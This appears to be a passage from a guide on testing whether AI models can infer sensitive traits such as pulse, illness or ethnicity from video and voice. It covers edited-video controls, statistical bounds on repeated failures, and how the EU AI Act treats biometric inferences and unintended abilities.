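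Each person wears a pulse sensor while a camera films them for 30 seconds at rest and 30 seconds after exercise. The developer stores the video uncompressed at 30 frames a second. Editing software then makes two copies of each resting video, identical except for a steady pulse of 72 bpm in one and 132 bpm in the other.

Comparing these two rates helps check the test itself, because they look the same at one frame a second if both start at the same point in the beat. If the model can still tell the copies apart, the editing has probably left some other trace.

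There are now four videos per person, or 480 in total. The developer shows the model each one at 1, 10 and 30 frames a second, with and without tools, which gives 2,880 answers for each wording of the prompt. With tools, the model can open the original file and run code. The prompt asks for a single number, and the developer counts refusals separately. Testing a version of the model from before refusal training would reduce the number of refusals.

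Before testing the model, the developer runs ordinary pulse software on the same resized frames at 10 and 30 frames a second, to confirm that they still contain the pulse.

The unedited videos show how much a user could learn from the model's answers. Suppose heart rates average 70 bpm at rest, with a standard deviation of 10, and 110 bpm after exercise, with a standard deviation of 15. If both follow bell curves, the best constant guess is 86 bpm, which is off by about 21 bpm on average. A model that detects sweating and answers 70 or 110 accordingly would be off by 10 bpm on average, without measuring anyone's pulse.

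The edited videos rule out this explanation. For each pair, the developer checks whether the model gives a higher number for the copy with the faster pulse, and counts a tie as half a success. A model that guesses will get 50% on average. With 120 pairs, it will score above 57.5% only about one time in 20.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 50% in every condition | No sign of the ability in these conditions |
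| Above chance at 10 or 30 frames a second, tools off | The model detects the pulse in the frames |
| Above chance only with tools on | The model runs a program |
| Above chance at one frame a second, tools off | A flaw in the edited videos |

Three frame rates, two tool settings and three skin-tone groups give 18 comparisons. If the results were independent, a model that only guessed would have a 60% chance of passing at least one at the 5% threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The developer should therefore choose one main comparison in advance, such as all 120 people at ten frames a second with tools off, and repeat any other surprising result with new participants.

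Editing can also hide differences between skin tones. If the software gives every face an equally strong pulse signal, it removes the effect that makes the pulse harder to read on dark skin. The software should preserve the natural strength of each person's signal. The developer should report coverage as well as error for every group.

If the model fails, the developer trains it on labelled videos of other people, starting with 16 and going up to several thousand, and gives the control model the same training. The developer then repeats the test on both models.

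### What 100 failures in a row can rule out

For some inferences, a lucky guess is so unlikely that every success counts. Naming someone's exact home address from a photo is one example. Suppose a model fails to do this in 100 independent trials. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the usual 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

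(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The model could still succeed about 3% of the time, which would mean 30,000 addresses from a million photos. The rate could be much higher in small subgroups.

| Independent trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 2 | 78% |

The last row is not far-fetched. Only two people in the analysis by Nowara and colleagues had the darkest skin type.

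The trials also have to be independent. A model that fails on one clip of a person will probably fail on that person's other clips too, so a hundred clips of five people count as fewer than 100 independent trials. In the extreme case, they count as only five, and the upper limit is 45%.

The heart-rate test has a similar limit, even though guessing succeeds half the time. If the model can read the pulse of a share *q* of people and guesses for everyone else, it will rank 50% + *q*/2 of the pairs correctly. If it scores 50% on 120 pairs, its true score could be as high as about 57.5%, which would make *q* 15%. Within a skin-tone group of 40 people, *q* could be as high as 26%. Lowering the upper bound on *q* to 3% would need about 3,000 pairs.

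### Which inferences the EU AI Act restricts

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, restricts several kinds of inference from *biometric data*. The term covers data, such as images of a face, that result from technical processing and relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission reads the term as including data that cannot identify the person, which the GDPR's definition excludes. The think tank points out that the Act's recitals make this reading debatable.

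The strictest rules are outright bans. A second group of systems, called *high-risk*, is legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The table combines the think tank's account with the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

| Inference about a person from biometric data | Status |
|---|---|
| Race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation | Banned |
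| Emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Emotions elsewhere | High-risk |
| Ethnic origin, health, genetic data | High-risk |
| Age, gender | Usually not high-risk |

The draft puts race and ethnic origin in different rows, although one answer from a model could easily reveal both. High-risk rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

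From 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system professionally must tell the people exposed to it. This includes systems that categorise people by age or gender. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), the duty applies to later analysis of recordings as well as to live use, with an exception for some law enforcement uses.

Heart rate is hard to place in these categories. It isn't an emotion, and the Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. But heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the Commission's draft treats a smartwatch system that tracks heart rate to detect feelings as high-risk. A system that used the pulse to sort people into healthy and ill might also be high-risk, since the draft gives the similar example of software that infers the stage of a disease from the way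 patients walk. It's less clear that merely displaying someone's heart rate assigns them to a category.

These biometric rules don't cover inferring income from a living room or occupation from a uniform. The draft explicitly excludes categorising people by their clothes, accessories or social media activity. Data-protection law may still apply to such inferences.

### How a law based on purpose treats an unintended ability

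The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Its definition of biometric categorisation also depends on purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a system's intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If a general-purpose model has accidentally learned to detect illness in a voice, that ability alone doesn't make detecting illness its intended purpose.

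But a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules just by leaving the subject out of its documentation. Under the same draft, a system presented as useful for almost anything also counts as intended for high-risk uses, unless the provider consistently excludes them. This applies especially when such a use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. The draft, which the Commission published for consultation, is not binding.

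If this reading holds, test results could affect a system's legal status. A developer that knows its model can detect illness in a voice will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen this use. Developers would have a reason to test for such abilities and clearly exclude their use, but also a reason not to test.

The law can also apply to whoever uses the model. The ban on inferring emotions at work covers use as well as sale, so an employer who uses a chatbot to judge employees' moods from their voices could break it even if the provider never intended that use. A company that changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose to a high-risk one may take on the provider's obligations. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the workplace ban covers software with another main function, such as a meeting transcriber that can also infer emotions.

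In 2026, the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The amendment left the definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation unchanged, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two bans, on sexual images of real people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. A provider can break these bans without intending to produce such material, if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

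That test suits unintended abilities much better, because it depends on what a system reliably does. But it applies only to the two new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. To extend it to personal inferences, lawmakers would have to decide whether a guess no better than chance should count, since almost any chatbot can be made to guess at someone's illness.

The amendment also allows developers to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards such as restricted access and later deletion. Comparing a model's errors across ethnic groups seems to qualify. Testing whether a model can detect illness at all is less clearly a test for bias, so it is safer to get participants' consent.

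### What to test first

The easiest check is whether the signal survives preprocessing. An evaluator can often run it with ordinary software and a few recordings, and the result can make some more demanding tests unnecessary.

Among the signals that survive, illness and ethnic origin in speech deserve early attention because end-to-end voice models receive the sound in fine detail, the existing evidence is weak, and a correct inference could do serious harm. For video, the developer should test breathing before the pulse if the model receives only one frame a second. Heart rate is also worth testing early with the model's tools turned on, because programs that can measure it already exist.

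Training on hundreds of examples makes most sense when prompting has failed to reveal an ability that would be dangerous if it existed. Evaluators should still spend part of their budget screening many traits that nobody suspects a model can infer, since testing only plausible signals would have missed the ability of models to infer race from X-rays.
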